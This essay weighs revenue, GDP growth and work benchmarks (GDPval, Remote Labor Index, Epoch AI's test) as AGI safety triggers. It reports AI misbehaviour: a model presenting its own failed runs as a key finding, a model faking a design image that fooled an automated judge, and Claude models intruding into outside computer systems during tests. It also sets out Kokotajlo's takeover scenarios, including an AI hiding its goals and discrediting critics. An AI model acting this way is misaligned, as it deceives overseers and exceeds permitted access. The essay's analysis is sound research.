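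He no longer believes that AI must learn like a human before it can automate AI research. He expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and to produce systems with the general abilities they now lack. If he is right, low revenue could be an accurate sign that models can't do most jobs, perhaps only a year before they can do nearly all of them. A trigger set at, say, $1 trillion in annual revenue might not fire until that year was almost over.

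### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute AI's modest economic effects to the delay that Patel dismissed. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguishes between methods, applications and adoption. Methods, such as large language models, can improve suddenly. Applications, the products that developers build with those methods, take longer because each has to work reliably for its particular use. Adoption is limited by how fast people and organisations can change their habits, which took decades with earlier technologies of this kind.

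In slides that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the sequence with software. A language model is the method, an AI code editor is a product built on it, and people who use AI to make simple apps for themselves are early adopters.

Nadella similarly told Patel that before personal computers, multinationals made sales forecasts by circulating faxes and office memos. Spreadsheets and email changed the whole process, not just the speed of each step, and he expects AI to require the same kind of redesign of office work.

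Two of the main arguments for watching the economy give opposite explanations for the same low revenue. If Patel's 2025 argument is right, revenue is a fairly prompt measure of general ability, whereas if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a model could have an ability for years before it showed up in revenue. All three writers think benchmark results exaggerate how much real work a model can do. But a revenue trigger depends on Patel's argument, because if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, it would measure how quickly firms reorganise.

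Narayanan and Kapoor can accept a long delay because they expect harm to be delayed too. They think both benefits and risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". If so, regulators and the firms that adopt AI would still have time to act after a sudden improvement in methods, as each application came into use.

Narayanan and Kapoor are not proposing a revenue trigger, and they reject the reasoning behind one. In AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that shares the essay's name, they write that a company's declaration of AGI "is not an actionable event", whatever definition the company uses. They agree that AI which outperformed people at most economically valuable work would matter enormously, but they take OpenAI's definition to describe the state of the world rather than the abilities of a system.

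Their example is medical research. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, so no laboratory test of the model can settle the question. Nobody would know the answer until AI had spread through the economy. They conclude that definitions based on impact have no practical use, because such definitions can't be used to predict where that slow process will end.

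Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, meaning that institutions should be able to absorb and adapt to harms they did not foresee. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they want policymakers to "react nimbly to unforeseeable impacts" and not rely on prediction. A revenue threshold fixed years in advance would depend on such a prediction, since someone would have to guess how much money AI earns before it becomes dangerous.

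They do want early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. In 2025 they doubted this would bring sudden change but acknowledged they could be wrong. They also pointed out that definitions of AGI don't capture self-improvement, since a developer could reach AGI while still far from it, or the other way round.

Narayanan returned to the subject in a 2026 note on the Anthropic figures that Patel found striking. He doesn't think they imply that an intelligence explosion is close. He observes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects people to remain essential for the parts of a job that nobody can specify as a task, and he welcomes this because it keeps them in control. A fully closed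 loop of AI research could end that control, so he considers such a loop a more important and more practical target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power or harm.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, three days before Patel published his new forecast. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and they want resilience to become central to managing AI risks. But they list both the speed of adoption and the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the things society needs evidence about. Patel and Narayanan now disagree about how far automated research will go, but both think it needs monitoring, and sales figures are a poor way to monitor it.

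### What an economic trigger would assume

These arguments could still support a trigger based partly on the idea that markets test reliability on real tasks. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this is weak evidence of its ability to practise law. The exam rewards recall, while the most important legal work, such as preparing filings, has no single correct answer. They see the same gap between games and driving. AlphaZero taught itself board games in a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not let them learn from unlimited crashes. A firm that keeps paying for an AI system has presumably tried it on its own work and decided that the savings outweigh the errors.

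The trouble is that customers test for usefulness, not danger, and a dangerous model may earn very little.

Defenders of an economic trigger would also argue that economic data are harder to fake than benchmark scores. Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who says that billions of dollars are spent paying experts to write questions and example answers for the exact abilities that benchmarks measure. Choosing an easy test can also make AI look more capable than it is. Metaculus, a forecasting site, defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Its forecasters gave a 95% chance of parity by 2040, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the definition too weak to show even whether AI will replace professional workers. World economic growth is much harder to manipulate, because no developer controls the statistics of every large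 country.

A company has far more control over its own revenue, and even more over its revenue forecasts. *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* reports that when Patel asked Nadella about laboratories that projected $100 billion in revenue for 2027–28, he answered that there were "all kinds of incentives right now".

Finally, a trigger based on economic results rests on the assumption that AI must be widely used before it can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor defend a version of this assumption by distinguishing capability from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. People decide how much power an AI system gets when they choose what it may access and who supervises it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that businesses have good reasons not to deploy AI without oversight, and that regulation can strengthen those reasons.

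Nadella relies on liability law. He told Patel that nobody can deploy such systems today unless a person takes legal responsibility for them, so a runaway AI would become a legal problem before it became a wider danger. Patel objected that one of the world's many societies might have more permissive laws. Nadella answered that rogue states already face consequences.

Liability and customer supervision do little about a thief who steals a model, a single malicious user, or a developer that runs a dangerous model only on its own computers. Each of them can cause serious harm without a large market.

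## The case for counting the ability to do the work, whether or not it is used

If a model can cause serious harm without a large market, that is a reason to prefer an ability definition of AGI, which counts the paid work a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it for that work. Nilsson's revised employment test was an early version. Researchers have since tried to define the idea precisely and, more recently, to measure how much of this work systems can do.

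### Feasibility and potential

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore advantages that come only from being human, such as being accepted on a jury. The definition ends with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." It is stricter than the Charter's because it covers every task and requires the machines to be cheaper as well as better.

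The survey also suggests that it is hard to get people to ignore adoption. Some respondents answered a similar question about occupations, with the same instruction to ignore adoption. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they are almost 70 years apart. They suggest, among other explanations, that some people may have read the occupations question as requiring adoption despite the wording, or that answers may have differed because respondents had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. If the first explanation is even partly right, anyone who drafts a trigger should say more than once that it doesn't depend on adoption.

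Feasibility can also be defined too loosely for a safety trigger, which is more reliable if it applies to a model that exists. For 39 narrower tasks, the survey called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, build a system to do it within a year. By that definition, AI could reach a milestone before anyone had built the system, and an outside examiner would have nothing to test. The examiner would have to rely on a forecast, and these forecasts have proved inaccurate. The respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, but AI solved a long-standing problem after three years.

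*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, includes "Focus on Potential, not Deployment" among its six principles for defining AGI. Under this principle, demonstrating that a system can perform the required tasks at the required level is enough to call it AGI. A definition that required AI to have replaced a certain share of labour would need real-world deployment, while one based on being *capable* of replacing that share would not.

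Their reason is that deployment depends on law, social acceptance, ethics and safety as well as on what the system can do. For example, a laboratory might decide that a finished model is too dangerous to release and keep it on its own servers. Under a definition that requires deployment, the model wouldn't count as AGI, so the decision not to release it would also keep the safety trigger from firing.

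Morris and colleagues think the Charter's definition wrongly depends on use, because a system produces no economic value until it is used. Changing "outperform" to "are able to outperform" would make it clear that ability is enough.

*Levels of AGI* also replaces the single threshold with grades. A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. The paper places the Charter's standard one grade higher, at "Exceptional". A regulator could attach a different precaution to each grade instead of waiting for a single declaration.

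*A Definition of AGI* (2025) leaves economics out of the definition altogether and compares AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It points out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. That is a good objection to defining AGI by revenue, but a much weaker one to defining it by the ability to do the work, since an iPhone can't do an accountant's job.

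### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* tests this kind of ability. In the paper, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) argue that adoption rates and GDP growth are lagging indicators, and that testing models directly can show their economic relevance before they are widely adopted.

The team began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it chose the occupations with the largest total wages, provided they were mostly digital. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency, were computer work. This gave 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

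Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product a professional delivered, such as a slide deck, spreadsheet or design file. An expert needs seven hours on average to complete a task.

OpenAI's published results cover 220 of these tasks. A grader from the same occupation received the request and two or more unlabelled deliverables and ranked them, which took over an hour per comparison. OpenAI ran each model three times on each task and had three people grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The grading was not perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Two human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, so judgments of professional quality depend partly on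 the grader.

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the AI's work, and the headline figure adds ties. If the AI's work were exactly as good as the professional's, wins and losses would be equally common, and the headline figure would be (1 + *t*) ÷ 2, where *t* is the share of ties. Parity is therefore a little above 50%, or 55% if one comparison in ten were a tie. The best model in the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. Several generations of models have followed, so that score is now mainly useful as a starting point.

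A win rate doesn't measure how bad the losses are, so a model that loses narrowly gets the same score as one that loses just as often because it invents figures. The score also depends on how much effort the tester puts into using the model well. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its work and look at its own pages as images, the win rate rose by five percentage points. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could leave such instructions out.

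*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related objection to every definition of this type: the party claiming AGI also chooses the tasks and can widen or narrow the set later. OpenAI chose the tasks in GDPval, but a competitor's model came first, so there is little sign that OpenAI favoured its own products. It also had no obligation that depended on the score. When a costly safety measure does depend on the score, someone other than the developer should choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts.

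### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, describes a test built from complete freelance jobs. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers, bought mostly past work from them, and kept 240 projects in fields including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each project has a brief, the input files and the version the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

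Evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is acceptable and satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's. The team first tried detailed checklists but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, much more often than GDPval's graders did.

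The researchers also proposed a measure that takes cost into account, as Grace and colleagues' definition does. They call it autoflation, and it is the percentage by which the whole set of projects becomes cheaper if each one goes to the cheapest worker, human or AI, who can complete it:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful costs) ÷ (sum of the human costs)

Suppose people charge $200 for one project and $800 for another. An AI completes the first for $50 and fails the second. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $850, so autoflation is 15%, although the automation rate is 50%. The formula leaves out what the client spent on the failed attempt and the time it took to notice the failure.

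When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a Center for AI Safety update that the newsletter Import AI (2026) dates to July 2026, gives the newest scores: 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. (Import AI gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) The best rate rose about sixfold in nine months.

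Some of that rise probably came from a better set-up. The newer models had over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, not far below the median human price. If it had spent the full budget every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, compared with an average human price of $633. The true cost was lower because most runs stayed within the cap, but doing the work more cheaply is clearly a separate requirement from doing it better.

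Human grading is slow, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on earlier models. The judge put the models in roughly the right order, but it badly overestimated the new ones. It scored GPT-5.5 as meeting the standard on 17.9% of projects, while human evaluators had found 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design. Anyone who opened the underlying 3D model could see that it was malformed, but the judge couldn't reliably use the software. A regulator who set a threshold at 15% and relied on this judge would have had a false alarm.

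### Epoch AI's test on its own work

An employer can also test AI on the work it pays its own staff to do. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI tried this with three tasks, mostly his own, in *How close is AI to taking my job*. The AI failed all three. Epoch later expanded the experiment to six models and 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

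Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported the first results in October. Staff graded each piece of work against the requirements they would apply to an employee, and 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this is a failing mark and doesn't mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was studying.

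In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models. None met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score almost the same on Epoch's index of general capability.

"None on any task" understates what the models can do. Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops each task once AI can do it will always show a pass rate near zero. This is sensible for an organisation that wants to know what remains for people to do, but a trigger set at, say, half of all tasks would need to include the tasks AI can already do.

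The test is also small, and one research organisation's work provides little evidence about nursing, sales or construction. Its strength is that the graders knew exactly what they wanted and would have had to deal with the consequences of the result.

### Why the tests disagree

Two sound results available in October 2025 differed widely. AI nearly matched professionals on GDPval but failed 97.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. A more recent test, AA-Briefcase, widens the range further. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis built it from four projects, each representing several weeks of office work, with 91 tasks and thousands of files. Fable 5 came first but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* (2026).

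| Test | What the AI receives | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | One task with full instructions | A grader ranks the work level with a professional's or above it | 47.6% (October 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | A whole freelance project with its brief and files | A reasonable client would accept it in place of the professional's | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | A task from a long project with thousands of messy files | The work meets every criterion | 3% (2026) |
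| Epoch AI's test | A task from Epoch's own work | The work meets the standard for an employee | No task (November 2026) |

The difference between isolated tasks and whole jobs is part of the explanation. If a project has ten steps and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it will get all ten right only about 60% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Longer projects should then be harder for AI, but on the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as the time a professional needed went up. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that takes a person hours, yet failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The kind of work may therefore affect success more than its length does. The index includes a lot of 3D modelling, video and audio, while many GDPval tasks end in a document or a spreadsheet.

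"Outperform humans" also doesn't specify a standard of success, and the choice of standard makes a large difference. A report that meets 19 of 20 requirements scores 95% if the grader counts requirements, and zero if the client needs all 20. Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026) describes an MIT study that graded AI's work on a scale from 1 to 9. In late 2025, models reached 7, which meant usable without edits, on roughly 65% of tasks. They never had more than a 50% chance of reaching 9, or "superior", however long the task.

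Performance also depends on how fully the task is explained. GDPval gives the model everything it needs in the request, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. At work, people often have to work out what the task is before starting. AA-Briefcase scatters the relevant facts among chat messages, emails and meeting transcripts. At Epoch, models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a house style from examples.

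Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but they consider the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over whole professions. On that view, even the Remote Labor Index, where AI scores low, is easier than a job, because it excludes, for example, projects that require talking to the client.

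An ability definition therefore isn't a usable trigger until someone names the test and the pass mark. With a pass mark of 45%, GDPval would have set off the trigger in October 2025, but the Remote Labor Index would not have by July 2026.

### An earlier signal without the market's check

The main advantage of testing ability is that evaluators can do it early, before a model has any customers and even if its developer uses it only internally.

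A regulator that tests for ability instead of waiting for use gives up the evidence from paying customers. A firm that uses AI for a year finds errors that a grader would miss in an hour, and it tries the system on problems that no test designer thought of. The stricter tests recover some of this evidence by imitating a client or an employer, but they are expensive.

A safety trigger that relies on the market's check, though, could fire too late for some kinds of misuse, because customers may demand more reliability than an attacker needs. Customers reject an AI accountant that gets the books right one time in six, but someone trying to break into a computer network may accept those odds if failed attempts take little effort and go unnoticed. With a one-in-six chance on each independent attempt, ten attempts give about an 84% chance of at least one success. Other dangers do require reliability.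 For example, an AI system that tried to act against its developer's wishes for months without being caught would need to make few mistakes.

A regulator should therefore treat the low scores at Epoch and on AA-Briefcase as good evidence that firms can't yet hand over most office work to AI models, but as much weaker evidence that the models are safe.

### Whether broad ability tracks danger

Critics of economic definitions can fairly object that none of these tests measures danger. GDPval covers occupations chosen by their total wages, and the Remote Labor Index consists of jobs that clients wanted done. Making a floor plan or a tree-care advertisement has no obvious connection with building a weapon or evading human control. A model could get much better at such tasks without becoming more dangerous, or become much more dangerous with little change in its score.

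The argument for counting unused ability is that broad ability is relevant to many risks at once. Morris and colleagues note that some researchers use AGI to mark the point at which extreme risks appear. Such systems might be able to deceive and manipulate people, accumulate resources, take over key human roles or improve themselves. Many of these abilities would draw on skills that office work also requires, such as planning, persuasion, programming and recovering from mistakes. Morris and colleagues want each of their levels of AGI to come with a list of the risks it introduces. A general test could also give some warning of dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which a test of one harmful ability can't do.

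The defence is strongest when scores are high. If an AI system could do nearly all remote work to a client's satisfaction, it would be reckless to assume that it had none of the dangerous skills. Low scores are much weaker evidence of safety, because models do not acquire skills in the order that people do. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that gains strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. Dwarkesh Patel describes the same unevenness when he contrasts GPT-6's mathematics with its video editing. The Remote Labor Index includes video production but not research mathematics.

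Choosing different tasks could make the test a better measure of danger. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Dylan Patel (2026) think selecting tasks by their share of GDP is a mistake. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the most advanced models are especially valuable. Their benchmark covers 11 such fields, including cybersecurity, biology and recursive self-improvement, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% in November 2026. Several of the fields are both lucrative and dangerous, so a score on this benchmark should be more informative about risk than a score on floor plans and advertisements.

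The measure is still an average, so a model that is excellent at cyberattacks but poor at the other ten subjects could get a low score. *A Definition of AGI* recommends publishing an AI system's whole profile of abilities alongside its total score. Doing the same here would let a regulator set a limit on the cybersecurity result alone. That limit would be a dangerous-capability threshold, a trigger set on a specific harmful ability, and it would work whether or not the model met any definition of AGI.

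## The case that economic signals come too late for safety

Unlike a test of cyberattack skills, growth figures can't reflect a new model until firms have bought it and reorganised their work around it. Kokotajlo argues that people could lose most of their power to make AI safe during that wait.

### Two effects with separate delays

When Kokotajlo wrote his essay in 2020, forecasters often dated the arrival of powerful AI by the economic growth it would cause. He thought the event that matters for safety is instead the point of no return, which could come when a dangerous system goes into use, when its training ends, or years earlier if weaker systems have already set events on a bad course.

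He then considers what could make the world economy grow much faster. Space mining, fusion power and 3D printing seemed unlikely to do it within about twenty years, so any acceleration would probably be an effect of new AI abilities. Forecasting AI from growth figures is therefore like forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures. A point of no return would also be an effect of AI abilities, but not necessarily the same ones, and it would follow them after a delay of its own:

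- Date growth accelerates = date AI gains the abilities that raise growth + time those abilities take to spread
- Date of the point of no return = date AI gains the abilities that threaten human control + time those abilities take to do their damage

A growth trigger works only if growth accelerates early enough for statisticians to publish the figures, and for someone to act on them, before the point of no return. Suppose that in 2030 AI becomes good enough to transform the economy, but firms take six years to put it to use. AI that could take over a government arrives in 2032 and takes one year to do so. Growth then accelerates in 2036, three years after the takeover, even though the economically useful abilities came first.

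Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two dates to fall close together. They would have to show that the dangerous abilities and the useful ones are closely related and that the delays are similar. If all the important abilities arrive at once, AI may improve too suddenly for growth to change in time. If they arrive separately, the dangerous ones could come before or after the useful ones, and no one can tell which from growth figures.

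### Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff

One of the definitions Kokotajlo criticized was the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow "takeoff". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries and fast if it lasted minutes to days. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) used economic growth instead, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

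Output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than the Industrial Revolution. He thought a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expected someone to build a slightly worse AGI first, which would already bring growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better system would.

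This is probably the best argument for a growth trigger, since nobody could overlook growth of 19%. But according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, in which case the four-year doubling would not come first. His main opponent in that debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI killed everyone. If Yudkowsky is right, a trigger set at 10% would never fire.

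Even if Christiano is right about the takeoff, his reasoning is also a problem for the trigger. If the slightly worse AGI already has most of the military power, then the danger has arrived by the time growth reaches 19%.

Steady progress in AI can also look sudden in the statistics. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains this by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. Suppose, for example, that the AI part begins at 1% of the economy and doubles every year while the rest grows at 3%. World growth is about 4% in the first year and just under 10% in the fourth. It doesn't pass 10%, Nadella's benchmark, until the fifth year, and by the start of that year the AI part is already 16 times its original size.

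### How control could be lost before growth

Kokotajlo lists several ways in which the point of no return could come first. Three of them bear directly on economic triggers.

The simplest argument is about cost. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems and get cheaper later. AI probably has to be cheaper than human workers before it can speed up the whole economy, but a political faction might need only one very capable system to gain power. Kokotajlo imagines such a system costing $1 million a day to run, or $365 million a year, which is far too much to pay for an accountant's work but affordable for a large government.

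In another scenario, an AI has goals its developers did not intend and needs only to neutralise its opposition. It might do this by persuading officials that the safety method used to build it had worked and that the critics were paranoid. Many respected people would already be saying so, and the AI would just have to support them.

This assumes that the AI can hide its goals and that officials have no better evidence. The opposition has also grown since 2020, when Kokotajlo described it as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article for the news site Axios, quotes Sam Altman praising a proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. An AI trying to discredit safety concerns would therefore now have to discredit some of the people who built it.

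The third scenario is hoarding. In something like a cold war between superpowers, most of the world's best AI research might not be for sale, so technology that could speed up growth would not do so. This scenario requires the least speculation because companies already withhold some of their strongest models.

### The colonial precedent

Kokotajlo's historical example is the European conquest of much of the world. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to follow the same path it had since antiquity. Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, and world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Many of the conquered peoples passed the point of no return a century or more before anyone could have seen it in a graph of world output.

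Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the colonial precedent. It isn't clear, for example, what in colonial history would correspond to an AI that pursues the wrong goals. The growth record also shows more change than it first appears to. By the Maddison Project's estimates, the population of what is now the United Kingdom rose from 3.9 million in 1500 to 8.6 million in 1700, a growth rate nearly three times that of the previous five centuries. Population is only a rough guide to output, but these figures suggest that a statistician watching the leading countries rather than the world total might have noticed something unusual. When a reader raised them, Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent supported his argument less than he had thought.

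The example still helps show which economy a trigger should track. World totals combine the country that is pulling ahead with all the countries that aren't, so they are likely to change last.

### What Kokotajlo concedes

In his essay, Kokotajlo allows that the point of no return could come before growth speeds up, at the same time, or years afterwards, though he wrote in a later review of the essay that it will probably come before. His main claim is that growth is only loosely connected to what matters. That is enough to rule out growth as the only safety trigger, because a trigger that fires late in many plausible futures can't be relied on.

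One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can end human control, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that a real acceleration might require AI to automate, say, 30% of the tasks people do, and that by then it could well be capable of something irreversible. The 30% is a guess. The objection is more convincing for small changes, such as a rise in world growth from 3% to 4%, but an ordinary boom could also cause those.

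He also concedes that the market value of leading AI companies would be a significantly better measure than world output. Investors pay for profits they expect, so share prices can rise before the economy changes. Revenue also moves early. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. No comparable change had appeared in world growth.

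Kokotajlo's argument is therefore much stronger against a GDP trigger than against a revenue trigger. The main reason to distrust revenue is that developers get a lot of use out of models they aren't selling.

### Powerful models without customers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much the company's own researchers use AI agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. Each day, agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher, 11 times as much as before.

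To see what this means for a revenue trigger, suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers who each use that amount on 250 working days a year:

1,000 researchers × 250 days × $2,400 = $600 million

The laboratory would have used $600 million worth of AI without receiving any revenue for it. If it had sold the same use to another company, all $600 million would have counted towards the trigger.

The numbers of researchers and working days are invented for the illustration, and list prices are not what the AI costs OpenAI to run. The total could easily be higher, because the heaviest users pull the average above the median. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a top figure of $23,000 a day. The total could also grow quickly. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) estimates the recent trend from the same kind of list-price data.

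OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, but have complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". The company estimates that agents completed 46% of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though part of the rise may be because researchers got better at choosing what to hand over. Still, the agents' work is already affecting new models. Researchers who sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra credited them to people, but said OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Any danger from that improvement would have begun inside OpenAI, before GPT-6.2 Astra had any customers.

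AI use outside OpenAI lags behind use within it. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues find in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that Codex use is nearly universal within OpenAI but lower and more uneven elsewhere. In June 2026, the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output as in November 2025. A regulator who looked only at customers would have a poor picture of how OpenAI itself was using AI.

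Some models may never reach customers. More than two dozen sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Employees are debating whether to keep future models internal, and some think training should stop. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. But there is public evidence that powerful unreleased models exist, since an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

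If developers hold back the models they consider most dangerous, a revenue trigger will tend to miss those models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Revenue would partly reflect a withheld model if companies sold products based on it, and some people see this as a solution, but revenue would still not reflect the model's use in research.

A company could plan to have no revenue until it has built superintelligence. When Ilya Sutskever and two co-founders launched Safe Superintelligence in 2024, they announced that its one goal and only product would be a safe superintelligence. If a company kept to such a plan, a revenue trigger would exempt it throughout the period when outside supervision could do the most good.

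### Intrusions during testing

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests of a kind the company regularly runs before releasing a model. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, harmful software from Claude Mythos 5 reached outsiders' machines. Another incident involved a research model that Anthropic used only internally.

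The models caused this harm during testing, when they had no customers and therefore no revenue. Their developer, Anthropic, was also slow to notice. It didn't find one January 2026 incident until August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 test records had missed it.

Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that suited their task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. However, the models stuck to their assigned exercises and did not work with other AI agents or try to hide what they had done. They were also running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

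The incidents therefore refute the claim that AI must be widely used before it can do real damage. They are much weaker evidence for Kokotajlo's larger claim, because the damage was limited and nobody permanently lost control of anything. A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, also happened during a test, but the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

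### Risks that grow with adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risk comes mainly from deployment is right about many harms. AI can't put large numbers of people out of work until employers use it. A hospital becomes dependent on AI by reorganising around it and letting staff lose the skills to manage without it. A company gains a kind of power by supplying AI to most banks, newspapers and ministries. For these harms, sales and adoption figures measure part of the cause, so an economic trigger is sensible.

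Other risks depend on how many people have access, not how much they pay. Kokotajlo's list includes AI persuasion tools that damage public reasoning so badly that societies can no longer deal with AI risk. That would take a very large audience, but a free chatbot could reach one while earning little, so user numbers would be a better warning than revenue.

One determined person is enough for misuse, though the chance that a model's users include such a person rises with their number. Suppose one user in a million would attempt a serious attack with the model's help. With 1,000 users, the chance that at least one would is about 0.1%. With a million users, it is about 63%. If each of the million pays $20 a month, the developer earns $240 million a year, which is far too little to affect national statistics.

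| Risk | Does it need wide use? | Earliest step at which harm can begin | Would an economic trigger help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Yes | Adopted | Yes, if it uses adoption or revenue and not only employment |
| Dependence on AI | Yes | Adopted | Yes |
| Market power of AI companies | Yes | Adopted | Yes |
| Damage to public debate | A large audience, but not much revenue | Released | User numbers would help more than revenue |
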